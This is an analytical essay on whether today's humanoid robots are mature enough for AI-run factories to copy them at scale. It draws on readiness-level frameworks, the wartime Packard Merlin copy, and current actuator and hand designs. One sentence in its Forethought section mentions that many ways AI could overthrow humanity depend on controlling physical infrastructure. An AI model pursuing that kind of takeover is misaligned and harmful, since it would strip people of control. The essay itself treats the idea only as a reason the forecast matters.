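# Are general-purpose robots a mature design that AI could simply replicate?

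## The claim that AI could multiply robots by copying them

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production that would begin once machines could build more machines without being limited by the number of human workers. Researchers who forecast one think the output of steel, electricity, machinery and robots could double in about a year, rather than in decades as it does now. The forecasts need machines that can take over nearly every kind of physical work, and many rely on the general-purpose robot, which is meant to do many different physical tasks and switch between them with little new engineering. The best-known examples are humanoids, which have two arms and a roughly human shape and move on legs or a wheeled base. AI-run factories could simply make more of these robots if a good enough one already exists, but otherwise somebody has to finish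 inventing it first.

### Why workers set the pace

If a factory has a hundred machines and a hundred operators, the owner can order another hundred machines, but they will stand idle until another hundred people leave other jobs or reach working age. This limit is central to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026): however cheap machines get, "you cannot manufacture new workers". Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense, because nobody would be free to staff them.

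Automation has eased this limit for centuries without removing it. In a preliminary paper, the economists Jones and Tonetti find that the tasks people still perform continue to limit output, even after fast-improving machines have taken over most of the others.

If robots could do any factory job, including the jobs in the factories that make robots, their owner could manufacture the operators along with the machines. This year's robots would build next year's, and growth would compound. If the number of robots doubled every year, a thousand would become about a million in ten years and a billion in twenty. People who study this question therefore spend most of their effort estimating the doubling time, the period in which the number of robots or the output of the economy doubles.

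### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They think the speed matters because a country that led in AI and robotics might quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and because many of the ways in which AI could overthrow humanity depend on its control of physical infrastructure.

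Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work and AI systems tell them how to do it better, so no new robots are needed. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch each of them, give advice on the spot and coordinate whole sites. Davidson and Hadshar guess at a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output, made up of roughly a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs.

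Fully autonomous robot factories come next. Robots and other machines gradually take over physical work, while people keep the jobs in which they still have a strong comparative advantage. Eventually the machines do everything, including making more machines, and only then can they multiply without human labor. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things at or near the limits of physics. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill call these two later stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

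Davidson and Hadshar use "self-replicating robots" to mean an array of machines, spread over a set of factories, in which each machine makes parts for others and the array can reproduce itself. They warn that the phrase can mislead, since they do not mean a single robot that builds a copy of itself. Many of the machines may be humanoids at first, because today's equipment has handles, pedals and doorways designed for human bodies. Davidson and Hadshar expect large savings later, when machines and workplaces no longer have to suit people.

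*The Industrial Explosion*, summarised on the LessWrong forum, estimates that physical infrastructure could replicate itself about once a year if cheap and abundant AI labour controlled it. The estimate assumes that physical technology stays at today's level.

### Robots that drop from the sky

In one of the two calculations behind that figure, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that self-replicating humanoid robots "drop from the sky tomorrow". The robots can do every physical task as well as a person can, and they cost what humanoids cost today (taken to be about $100,000). An unlimited supply of AI systems directs them as skilfully as the most productive human workers would, and they multiply with no human help. Davidson and Hadshar then compare what such a robot would earn with what it would cost to build and, after several corrections, estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

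The comparison combines the price of robots that companies sell now with the ability of a robot that can do everything a manual worker does, which no company sells. This is valid if the bodies of today's robots are already good enough and lack only a competent controller. If those bodies need better hands or longer-lasting joints, the $100,000 is the price of a different product, and nobody knows what a robot that could do all the work would cost.

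Davidson and Hadshar themselves call the scenario unrealistic. They put less weight on it than on their other calculation, which compares the value that factories produce in a year with the value of the buildings and equipment inside them. They expect robots to improve gradually, with people helping to build them and existing factories switching over to robot production. The pace they estimate applies once machines have taken over physical labour. They also write that "once we develop perfect humanoid robots" it will take years to produce millions, which puts development before multiplication. They estimate the multiplication in detail but give no comparable estimate for the development.

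### Binder's version

Binder makes the case more firmly. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, even assuming no new technologies and no AI that improves itself into superintelligence. He does assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. But his calculation does not require AI to replace doctors or babysitters, because the growth rates depend mainly on automating the sectors that produce goods (manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities), as he explains in a footnote to Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer technical series on the same subject.

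Binder writes that "hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." His main evidence is that machines have done skilled work for decades when people operated them remotely, and he infers that an AI able to do every remote job could operate them too. But he grants that current AI is not close to AGI, and that if AGI arrived today, the factories and machines needed to automate production would not yet exist. His forecast starts with robot production near zero.

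The assumption of "no new technology" does not apply to the robots themselves, which is clearer in the technical series than in the essay. In Part 1 of the series, Binder says that current humanoids may lack dexterity and intelligence, and that advanced AI would make these problems "straightforwardly solvable". His growth rates exclude any technological improvement beyond what automating human labour requires. In a reply to a reader, he says he assumes the research and development behind AI and robotic workers is already finished.

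The same exception appears in how Binder builds the model. He works from input-output tables, government statistics that record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables he uses date from 2017 and have no row for the kind of robot he needs, so he makes one up from industries he thinks similar: 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment. He uses a car factory to stand in for the plant. That is a reasonable way to guess what a robot would cost in materials and equipment, but it doesn't show whether the robot works. In Part 2 of the series, on the transition from today's economy, he likewise starts from a mature automated economy and acknowledges that an initial period of learning would add time.

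None of this is a mistake in the mathematics. Binder argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. I think this is the fairest statement of where the dispute lies, and it means the question is one for people who know about robots. A forum user who reposted a podcast interview with Binder, Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly commented that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

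### Copying and inventing

A manufacturer that wants more of a proven product needs capital, parts, floor space and time. Any of these can run short, but a planner can list them, price them and estimate when they will be available. Binder's example of fast construction is the Shanghai factory that Tesla built in 168 days to make a car it already knew how to produce.

An unproven product is harder to schedule, because nobody knows how many redesigns it still needs or whether the next one will work. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, illustrates the difference. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asks whether it would be right to extend the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as sophisticated as human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee, a journalist who has long covered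 self-driving cars, agrees that manufacturing growth and falling costs become very predictable once they have started, but says that reliability does not. He gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago. People tried to extrapolate to 99.99 per cent, but the date turned out to be very hard to predict. Cotra thinks she and Lee disagree because they have different views on whether existing humanoids count, and therefore on whether a trend has begun.

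Waymo is a weaker precedent than it looks, though, because Lee himself describes self-driving as mostly a story of software progress, and Binder and Forethought already assume competent software. An advocate can argue that with AGI the wait for the last fraction of a per cent would have been short. That argument is harder to make about Lee's other example, a robot that goes back to the factory after a week's work because a motor in its elbow has ground down. A better controller might reduce the wear, but at some point an engineer has to redesign the joint.

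Copying such a robot would also copy the fault. Twice as many robots would have twice as many worn elbows, and more of their labour would go into repairs and replacements instead of increasing their number. If each robot wears out before it has done as much work as its replacement requires, the robots cannot multiply at all, however many factories their owner builds.

Some advocates accept that invention has to come first and expect AI to get through it quickly. The essay series *Situational Awareness*, in its chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, predicts that superintelligent AI systems would "solve robotics" and make leaps in other fields within years, and that an industrial explosion would follow. This may prove right, but it is a different argument from the one about today's technology, and it depends on how fast a superintelligence could do engineering, which is uncertain. Davidson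 and Hadshar caution that some kinds of technological progress may have to wait for physical infrastructure for experiments. Robotics could well be one of them. A developer can test many joints at once and load them harder than normal use would, but somebody has to build the joints and run them until they break.

### Three claims under one name

The claim that AI could copy "current physical technology" could be about the humanoids now on sale, their bodies without their current software, or every machine in the economy.

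In its most literal form, the claim is that factories could copy today's humanoids, with the hands, joints, batteries and control software that customers now receive, and that the copies could then build more. Neither Forethought nor Binder defends this version. Even Cotra, who thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems will be able to sustain and expand themselves without people, says that existing humanoids are "not very useful right now". This version has to be judged on robots that customers already have, not on better models promised for next year. The relevant evidence is what these robots do without help on an ordinary shift, how long they run before they fail, and what they cost to buy and keep running.

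Binder's remark about hardware is part of a more optimistic claim that today's robot bodies would be enough if a sufficiently capable AI controlled them. Cotra leans this way too, and expects "bad brains" to be a bigger obstacle than bad bodies. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so if only software is missing, one success in a laboratory could make every existing body useful, and the factories that make those bodies could expand at once. Lee disagrees. He doubts that current robots match the human body in balance and in handling objects, and he sees a large gap in energy efficiency, durability and the cost of repair. A robot dropping a part is weak evidence of bad hardware, since the fault may lie in its program. Settling the question requires evidence that separates hardware faults from software faults, such as what the same body can do under a skilled human operator, or which failures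 would remain under any controller.

The broadest claim is that the whole existing stock of machines, from machine tools to excavators, could reproduce itself if AI ran it. This claim hardly depends on humanoids. It is close to what Davidson and Hadshar mean by an array, and Binder expects a workforce of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases of many sizes. He uses humanoids in his calculations as a conservative stand-in because he reasons that a sufficiently capable humanoid could certainly replace a human worker, and that a more specialised machine would often do the job for less.

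Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains the purest form of this argument. Binder lets his model choose among production methods that American industry used in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Older methods often used more labour and less machinery, which would suit an economy where labour had become cheap. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better bargain than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. The 1947 mill has already been invented, but robots would have to do the work of its fifty workers, and Binder takes those robots from his 2017 model, where he assembled their recipe from other industries.

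Together, existing machines already reproduce themselves with help from human workers. The claim that AI could multiply robots by copying them depends on which jobs those workers do and whether purpose-built equipment could take over those jobs one by one. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of a job while a person carries parts to the robot, repairs it or unloads the self-driving truck. If he is right, the remaining work might require a general-purpose robot, though it might not if engineers can rearrange the work so that nobody has to carry the parts.

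The same evidence can therefore matter much more to one claim than to another. If a humanoid in a car plant breaks down every month, that is a serious objection to copying today's humanoids as they are. It counts against today's bodies only if the cause is mechanical, and it barely affects the claim about the whole stock of machines unless the jobs left over turn out to need a humanoid.

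## How to tell whether a machine is ready to be copied

A design is mature when engineers know its parts, performance, failures and production process well enough that another factory could make it and expect the same result. Neither a good demonstration nor a large number of orders can establish this. Engineers and economists have developed better tests for aircraft engines, spacecraft and weapons, and most of them also apply to robots.

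### The job comes first

Before looking at any robot, an assessor should write down the job: the tasks, the objects, the speed, the hours, who else will be in the room and how much human help is acceptable. The assessor needs this description to judge whether the robot serves its purpose, as well as whether it meets its specification. NASA's systems engineering directive, *NPR 7123.1D*, calls the first check validation and the second verification. A robot can meet every tolerance in its specification and still be too slow for the production line.

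The job description for an industrial explosion is long because the robots must do the work of making more robots, including the gearboxes, the wiring and the upkeep of the plant. A robot that moves boxes between two conveyors may be mature for that job, but this is almost no evidence about whether the forecast is right. An assessor who writes the job description after watching the demonstration will pass nearly any robot, because the description will be fitted to what the robot has just done.

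Once the job is fixed, there are five things to check:

1. Have the makers of such robots converged on a design?
2. Does the robot do the job outside demonstrations?
3. Does it last?
4. Can its maker produce it repeatedly at a known cost?
5. Can another factory reproduce it from the documents?

Doing the checks in this order saves effort, because an endurance record for a hand loses most of its value if the maker then redesigns the hand, and a robot's price matters little until the robot can do the job. The industrial arms that weld car bodies pass all five checks for that narrow job, so the standard can be met.

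### Have makers converged?

Scholars of innovation call the product arrangement that most makers in an industry settle on a dominant design, after which they compete mainly on cost and process. The theory goes back to a 1978 article by William Abernathy and James Utterback. In a young industry, companies try very different products and need production methods that can change with them. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, describes such production as flexible, fairly labour-intensive and somewhat erratic. Later a few approaches win out, volumes rise, and the standards for good performance become clearer. According to Murmann and Frenken (2006), a central idea in this literature is that companies then shift their research from the product to the process of making it.

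Shawn Cunningham reproduces a table by Bessant and Tidd that divides a product's history into fluid, transitional and specific phases. In the fluid phase, companies compete on what the product can do and often make major changes to it. In the transitional phase, at least one stable design exists, and rising volume forces major changes in production. By the specific phase, products are mostly alike, companies compete on cost, and improvements are small. To judge which phase a robot is in, an assessor can compare a company's last few models. The design is still fluid if the hand has gained fingers or wheels have replaced the legs, and it is probably settled if only the price and the defect rate have changed.

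The distinction affects how much a company can safely invest in copying. A production line built for one type of hand becomes useless when the hand changes, so a sensible company in the fluid phase keeps general-purpose machinery and people who can adapt. A company that builds a thousand factories during that phase risks having to refit all of them.

*Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs, Technological Innovations* (2005), an earlier version of Murmann and Frenken's paper, reports that researchers disagree about what causes a dominant design and about the level at which to look for one, such as the whole product or its parts. Aircraft engines show why the level matters. McCutcheon (2026), in *Packard Builds the Rolls-Royce Merlin*, a history compiled from American military archives, summarises a 1937 comparison of the British Merlin with its American rival, the Allison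 V-1710. The two had nearly the same frontal area and displacement, and their weights were within about 6 per cent of each other. But to keep up power in thin air, the Allison depended on a separate turbine driven by exhaust gas, and the Merlin on a supercharger geared to the engine. Their makers had converged on similar engines but not on how to supercharge them. An assessor should therefore look at a robot's arms, hands, legs and joints separately.

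Convergence is also only indirect evidence that a design is ready to be copied. Companies can settle on a common shape because they buy the same cheap parts or imitate the same successful video, before anyone has built a robot of that shape that does useful work. And one manufacturer might perfect a design that its rivals have not adopted, and another factory could still copy it.

### Does it work, and does it last?

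People usually judge a technology's maturity using NASA's scale of technology readiness levels. According to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*, NASA introduced the scale in the 1980s with seven levels and later expanded it to nine. Each level records what someone has demonstrated and under what conditions.

The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* reprints the nine technology readiness levels, of which levels 5 to 9 matter most here. For a factory robot, they would be roughly as follows. At level 5, a hand grips real car parts on a realistic test bench. At level 6, a prototype of the whole robot handles those parts in a convincing copy of the workplace, which the National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* describes as a major step up. At level 7, a prototype with most of the robot's functions handles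 the parts in the real factory. Level 8 requires the finished robot, with every function tested and its manuals complete. Level 9 requires a record of successful operation and engineers who support the robots in service.

Most public demonstrations of a new robot would establish level 6 or 7 at best. A robot would reach level 9 for a given job only if customers ran it on ordinary shifts, with objects and interruptions that its developers did not choose. A test of the narrower claim that today's robot bodies are good enough could fairly replace the software with a skilled human operator, but should keep all other conditions the same.

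NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, the agency's guidance for its own projects, rates a system by its least ready part, so a robot with motors at level 9 and a hand at level 5 is at level 5. If proven parts have never been put together, the whole system gets a lower level than the individual parts. The guidance also notes that people disagree about what a "relevant environment" is and when hardware counts as a prototype. It recommends that an experienced and well-balanced team make these judgments, but a company rating its own robot for investors may not have such a team.

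NASA's rule for heritage systems, meaning proven equipment in a new use, is the most awkward one for general-purpose robots. If both the arrangement of the equipment and its surroundings have changed, the equipment drops from level 9 to level 5 until engineers have examined the difference, although they may soon find the old and new uses similar enough for a 6 or 7. A robot's good record of moving boxes in a warehouse would not carry over to a foundry, particularly if the robot needed a new hand there. But a general-purpose robot is supposed to move from job to job, and to show that it can, a company needs results from many jobs, including some that it did not prepare for.

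Even level 9 doesn't establish how long a machine can run without failing. A spacecraft can reach it by completing its mission, even if its builders made only one, and the definition sets no minimum number of hours between failures. An assessor has to ask for that separately, and needs the hours each robot ran as well as the total. A hundred robots that each run for 100 hours accumulate 10,000 robot-hours, as does one robot that runs day and night for almost fourteen months. The hundred robots would reveal early failures and differences between units, but not a gear that starts to wear out after 2,000 hours.

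### Can the maker build it repeatedly?

A laboratory can bring a robot a long way up NASA's scale without knowing how to manufacture it. A working group from the US Defense Department and industry therefore developed a second scale, introduced in 2005, with ten manufacturing readiness levels. MITRE (2025), a research organisation that works for the US government, still describes the top levels in almost the original wording. The table condenses the Department of Defense definitions of the levels near the threshold.

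| Level | Design | Production | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Detailed design under way | Processes work in realistic factory conditions, with no reliance on a laboratory | Estimates come from the detailed design |
| 8 | Essentially complete, and stable enough for low-rate production | Processes are under control on a pilot line, and the supply chain is stable | Actual data confirm the cost model |
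| 9 | Major features stable and proven in tests, with minimal changes | Low-rate output meets the key tolerances | Low-rate output meets its cost targets |
| 10 | Few changes, mostly for quality or cost | Full-rate output meets every requirement, with all tooling and staff in place | Full-rate unit costs meet their goals |

A pilot line is a small production line with the same equipment, materials, instructions and skill levels as the real one. A product that succeeds there reaches level 8, which means its maker is ready to start producing it in small numbers. A forecast that factories will make millions of copies requires a design at level 10, or at least one at level 9 that only has to be produced in larger numbers.

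Level 8 on the manufacturing scale requires a technology at NASA's level 7 or above, and levels 9 and 10 require NASA's level 9. A company therefore can't reach the top of the manufacturing scale by mass-producing robots that don't do their job, as long as the assessor keeps the original definition of that job. If the company can redefine the job as dancing at trade fairs, it could reach level 10 with a robot that is useless in a factory.

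The Department of Defense itself cautions that the numbers are only names for stages and that the steps between them are not equal, so a product at level 8 is not four-fifths finished. "Full rate" means whatever rate the programme planned, so a plant could meet every requirement while making 2,000 robots a year and still have no supplier able to provide gearboxes for two million.

Permission to start production is poor evidence that a product is ready for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, compared weapons makers with four commercial manufacturers, including GE Aviation and Siemens Mobility. GAO's *Best Practices* (2010) found that the commercial companies would not begin production until their critical processes were repeatable and consistently made parts within quality limits. The scale of manufacturing levels then under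 discussion did not require this until later. Nearly two-thirds of the major weapon programmes that had entered production since 2000 reported that average unit costs rose by more than 5 per cent after the decision to produce. These figures do not test how well the scale works, because it was not yet compulsory, but they do indicate how often products enter production with unresolved problems.

One of GAO's cases is the Exoatmospheric Kill Vehicle, which destroys ballistic-missile warheads in flight. Engineers built the early batches by hand, so the vehicles differed from one another, and GAO expected this to make refurbishment difficult. A robot company whose engineers adjust each unit before it ships is in a similar position, however many units it has sold.

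### Can another factory build it? Packard and the Merlin

The most direct way to check this is to give the documents to a second factory, have it build the machine, and run the same tests on the copy and the original. The United States did something close to this in the Second World War with the Merlin, the Rolls-Royce engine that powered Britain's Spitfire and Hurricane fighters.

The search for an American company to build the Merlin engine began in May 1940. Chrysler examined one, and within days its president wrote that designing a new engine would be quicker than producing the Merlin. Ford was more willing and began reproducing the drawings. It estimated that 3,000 engines would cost $43.5 million, or $14,500 each, and that tools would add about $23 million, or roughly $7,700 per engine, though it called these figures pure guesses. Ford then refused to build engines for the British,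 and in late June a government adviser told it to pass the drawings, its data and a sample engine to the Packard Motor Car Company, as McCutcheon recounts.

Packard agreed to make the Merlin in September 1940 and adapted it to American mass production, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Packard V-1650 Merlin*. It had to convert the British drawings, and it had spent that summer negotiating with the Air Corps over fuel pumps, propeller fittings and much else that had to suit American aircraft. In March 1941 officials listed what might still delay production. Packard had at first received wrong or outdated drawings, and the British had sent 900 design changes in February alone, as McCutcheon records. Machinery was arriving late, Packard needed special tools for an engine made to foreign standards, and it was still building an organisation to make a product new to it.

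Officers were unsure how to tell whether the copy was good. One inspector had seen parts for the first engine that looked poorly made. He pointed out that an American test alone would not show whether a Packard engine was as good as a Rolls-Royce, and his colleagues proposed putting the first Packard engine through the British test as well.

The first Packard-built Merlin ran in May 1941 for about six and a half minutes, until its supercharger blades began to rub and the crew shut it down. At a public ceremony on 2 August, Packard demonstrated two engines on test stands. Publicity photographs such as Detroit Public Library's *Harley Whitmore congratulating George Boyette on production of first Packard Rolls-Royce Merlin* (1941) belong to a set celebrating the move from blueprint to production in forty weeks. But a military report from the day before the ceremony shows that, after a 50-hour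 endurance run, the first engine had damaged surfaces on its camshaft, its rocker shafts and the bolt holes of every connecting rod. That September, studs stripped out of an aluminium mounting on another engine because they had fine threads instead of coarse ones, a fault Packard was already correcting.

Full production began in 1942. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, American factories eventually made 55,511 Merlins for the Army Air Forces, and Packard made 54,714 of them. That output strongly supports the view that copying goes fast once it gets started. But Packard took about eleven months after the agreement to get two engines onto a test stand, and longer to reach full production, even though it had sample engines to take apart and Rolls-Royce representatives to consult.

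The comparison makes copying look a little harder than it is, because the design was still changing. Packard was making a new version, the Merlin XX, and in June 1940 an American colonel had heard that only one had ever flown. He thought installing it in large numbers was a major gamble. A factory copying a finished design would not have to absorb 900 changes in a month, and an advanced AI could presumably work through that many in an afternoon. The AI would have had more trouble with the lack of machine tools and gauges, which someone else had to make and which were holding up the first engine in March 1941.

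Copying gets much harder when the documents are missing. GAO found that a programme to upgrade the H-1 helicopter had underestimated how hard it would be to remanufacture the aircraft without historical drawings. After delays and rising costs, the programme gave up rebuilding the old airframes for one of its two models and bought new cabins. A robot maker with perfect computer models of every part can still fail this check if only a few technicians know how to tension a cable or calibrate a joint and nobody has written it down. An assessor can get an early impression by asking how many engineering changes the company makes each month, and how often a supplier has to call in the original designers.

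### A robot that only has to build robots

Companies that sell robots need them to be safe around people, and quick and durable enough to justify their price. Some advocates of fast growth reply that the first robots in an industrial explosion could be much worse. In their view, a "minimum viable" humanoid would only have to replace factory and construction workers. It might spend much of its time plugged into the wall, take twice as long over some tasks because its fingers are thick, and wear out after a year. Governments have accepted unfinished machines when the need was great enough, as the United States did with the B-29 bomber.

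This is a good argument against holding every robot to the standard of a consumer product. A robot in a plant doesn't have to cope with children, pets or a stranger's kitchen. Convergence also matters less, because an owner with enough money can freeze one workable design without waiting for the rest of the industry to agree. Behind a fence, with no people in reach, the robot can also be heavier and move less carefully. But that is possible only once people have left the plant, and even Forethought forecasts that people will work alongside the machines at first.

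Robots that wear out sooner have to build more replacements to increase their number at the same rate. If 1,000 robots last indefinitely, they can double their number in a year by building another 1,000. If all of them wear out by the end of the year, they have to build 2,000. The owner also needs the wear to be predictable. The owner can plan around robots that all last about a year, but will have a much harder time with robots that average a year because some fail in the first week and others run for three years.

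The other checks are harder to relax. A plant can make up for slow robots by using more of them, except in steps that must be finished before glue sets or metal cools. Extra time doesn't help a robot that can't feel that a screw has gone in crooked. If no machine can do a necessary job at any speed, the factory will still need people.

Repeatable production and complete documents matter as much for a crude robot as for a polished one, since making copies is its entire purpose. Packard could call on experienced engineers when the supplier's drawings were wrong. A factory run by AI might have software that is as good at engineering, but it would still need correct measurements, sound parts and a process that gives the same result each time.

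The minimum viable robot is also a new design. An engineer who removes most of the battery, thickens the fingers and moves the robot into a fenced factory has changed both the machine and its surroundings. Under NASA's rule for heritage systems, that would put even a proven robot back at level 5 until someone had tested the new version. The tests might go quickly, because the machine would be simpler and its job narrower, but a company would still have to build some of these robots and run them for most of a year to learn whether they last a year.

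## Whether makers have settled on a body and hands

Humanoid makers agree on most of the principles behind the body, less on its exact parts, and least on the hands. Disagreements between companies matter less for copying a robot than a company's repeated changes to its own parts.

### Motors and gears

A full-size humanoid has 28 to 44 joints, according to the free preview of humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026), an industry survey. Each joint needs an actuator, the unit of motor, gearing and electronics that moves it. Actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a robot's parts.

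Makers agree most about the motor. They use brushless electric motors, in which electronics switch the current through coils to keep permanent magnets turning. humanoid.guide finds that makers have clearly settled on this type over other electric motors. Boston Dynamics, long known for hydraulic robots, has switched its humanoid, Atlas, to electric motors, which leaves Sanctuary AI as the only major Western maker still using hydraulics.

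Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so most joints also need a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. With a 100:1 reducer, a motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute with 100 times the motor's turning force, minus a small loss to friction.

Makers use three kinds of reducer. In a planetary gearbox, a small central gear drives several gears around it, which run inside a toothed ring. It is efficient, but slight play between the teeth makes the joint less precise. A cycloidal reducer has an off-centre disc that rolls inside a ring of pins. Many pins share the load, so it survives impacts well, but it tends to be heavy. A strain-wave reducer, or harmonic drive, presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. It is compact and very precise, but the cup bends with every turn until it fatigues, and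 a hard knock can damage it.

Designers usually gear legs and arms differently. Legs often have low ratios of 5:1 to 10:1, and arms have strain-wave reducers with ratios of 50:1 to 160:1. With a low ratio, a push on the leg can turn the motor backwards. The leg therefore gives a little when the foot hits the floor, and the controller can estimate the force from the motor's current. A highly geared arm holds its position better but hardly yields, and it may need a separate force sensor to detect that it has hit something.

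Specialists disagree about the cycloidal reducer. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) describe it as common in elbows and count four in a typical humanoid. According to humanoid.guide, it is nearly absent from humanoids because of its weight. Jonathan Hurst, a roboticist at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, predicts in the company's *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* that a low-friction version will become the best choice for knees, elbows and other large joints. Still, all three kinds of reducer have long records in industry, so a company could choose one and copy it before specialists agree.

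### Screws, sensors and electronics

Some joints have to push hard over a short distance, and many robots that carry heavy loads use planetary roller screws for this. A motor turns a threaded shaft, and threaded rollers around it convert the rotation into a straight push, much as a car jack does. Engineers understand the mechanism well, but according to humanoid.guide, one step in making these screws is the hardest operation in the supply chain for humanoid actuators.

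Most modern joints also have two encoders, sensors that measure angle, one on each side of the gearing. The difference between their readings shows how far the joint has twisted under load, which gives a rough measure of force. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are ordinary goods, and Denain and Rivière find that the world already makes enough of them for far more robots than anyone now produces. The computer is also a separate product, although it may change often. Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in 2026 and plans to fit a much faster computer around April 2027, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026). Swapping the computer doesn't have to affect the joints, but it could change how much power and cooling the robot needs.

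Even so, most humanoids are not assembled from catalogue parts. McKinsey points out in *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* that suppliers have little reason to mass-produce parts specifically for humanoids, even where other industries know the underlying technology well, because too few companies want them. In 2022, Tesla demonstrated a rough prototype with what its engineers called "semi-off-the-shelf actuators" and a second robot with actuators Tesla had designed itself, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected*. Other major Western makers also design their own actuators because, according to humanoid.guide, no qualified suppliers existed when they began.

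A second factory therefore couldn't order the joints of such a robot from a catalogue. It would need the drawings for every actuator, and probably the special tools. Outsiders can't easily judge how good those actuators are, because Western makers publish almost no torque figures. Figure is one of the best-known American makers, and its most open disclosure is a set of labels in a teaser video.

### Five current robots

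Companies build humanoids for different customers, which explains some of the variety. The table compares five humanoids with legs. A degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move, so a hinge such as the elbow has one and a wrist that bends in two directions has two.

| Robot | Intended work | Body and hands | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Optimus, third generation | Factories, homes and care | Rotary and linear actuators; 22 degrees of freedom in each hand | First production-quality units in October |
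| Boston Dynamics Atlas, electric version | Factories | 56 degrees of freedom in total; human-sized hands with touch sensors; lifts up to 50 kg | Has sorted car parts in a television feature |
| Agility Digit | Warehouses and factories | Legs that yield like springs | At work for customers, in enclosures away from people |
| Unitree G1 | Mainly research | Child-sized, with low-cost parts; carries a couple of kilograms | On sale since 2024 |
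| 1X NEO | Homes | Light, yielding body, to reduce injuries if it falls | Home trials planned by the end of the year |

Most of the details on Digit, the G1 and NEO come from Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter whose reporter interviewed many people in robotics. The Atlas figures are second-hand, from JLW Newsletter (2026).

The specifications for Optimus are less certain. For the third generation, MeteoWeb's *Robot, Tesla svela a Shanghai il nuovo Optimus che parla e lavora* (2026) gives a weight of 57 kg, a height of 173 cm and a 2.3 kWh battery, but humanoid.guide's database entry *OPTIMUS GEN 3* lists 52 kg and 180 cm, and neither weight is reliable. MeteoWeb describes an official presentation in Shanghai in March, but months later Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 shows off a cleaner, factory-ready design* was still based on pictures hidden in Tesla's phone app because there had been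 no official reveal.

China has developed more than 400 complete humanoid products, over half of the world's total, according to official data in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. This count is weak evidence that makers haven't settled on a design. An industry with that many products could still have a dominant design, just as shops sell hundreds of nearly identical smartphones. The count would be much better evidence if it included how many of the robots have legs, which reducers they use and how their hands work.

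Changes within one company's range are more informative. The body of Optimus has hardly changed in four years, according to humanoid.guide, and Tesla has concentrated its changes in one subsystem, almost certainly the hand. Teslarati's comparison is consistent with this, as the new robot has better covers and sealed joints but otherwise looks like a tidier version of the prototype. Tesla has evidently settled on a body for its own robot. Digit's legs have changed more. Older versions stored energy in fibreglass springs, but a commenter who appears to work at Agility writes that motors and software can now produce the same springiness.

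### Legs or wheels

Some companies put the arms and torso on a wheeled base instead of legs. Wheels are cheaper to develop and make, and a wheeled robot stays upright when it loses power, whereas a walking robot can collapse. But wheels can't climb stairs or cross rough ground.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, predicts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that within fifteen years many machines sold as humanoids will have wheels for feet, one to three arms, and in many cases two-fingered grippers or suction cups for hands. Hurst expects humanoids to keep two legs. He argues that a robot in a narrow corridor has to balance on a small base while reaching high shelves, and that when something pushes it, a foot can move to a new point of support faster than a wheel can. Both men have money at stake, since Brooks's current company sells wheeled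 warehouse robots and Hurst owns shares in Agility.

Forecasts of fast industrial growth don't depend on either man being right about every robot. New factories can have flat floors and no stairs, so wheels would be enough there. But construction sites have mud, ladders and half-finished floors, so some of the work of building those factories may call for legs or for quite different machines. Legs are also a less mature design than wheels. Hurst thinks walking robots will need to replace today's flat metal plates with feet that strike with the heel and push off with the toe.

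### Where to put the finger motors

Makers agree least about the hand. According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, a human hand has roughly 20 to 27 degrees of freedom, and most robot hands can control far fewer independently, because one motor often bends several joints. Most of the muscles that power human fingers are in the forearm, and robot designers have to decide whether to put the motors there too.

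Putting the motors in the palm or fingers makes the hand self-contained and keeps the connections short, but small motors are weak and larger ones make the hand bulky. Tesla tried this design, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, later said the result was "giant hands that look weird", according to Droids.

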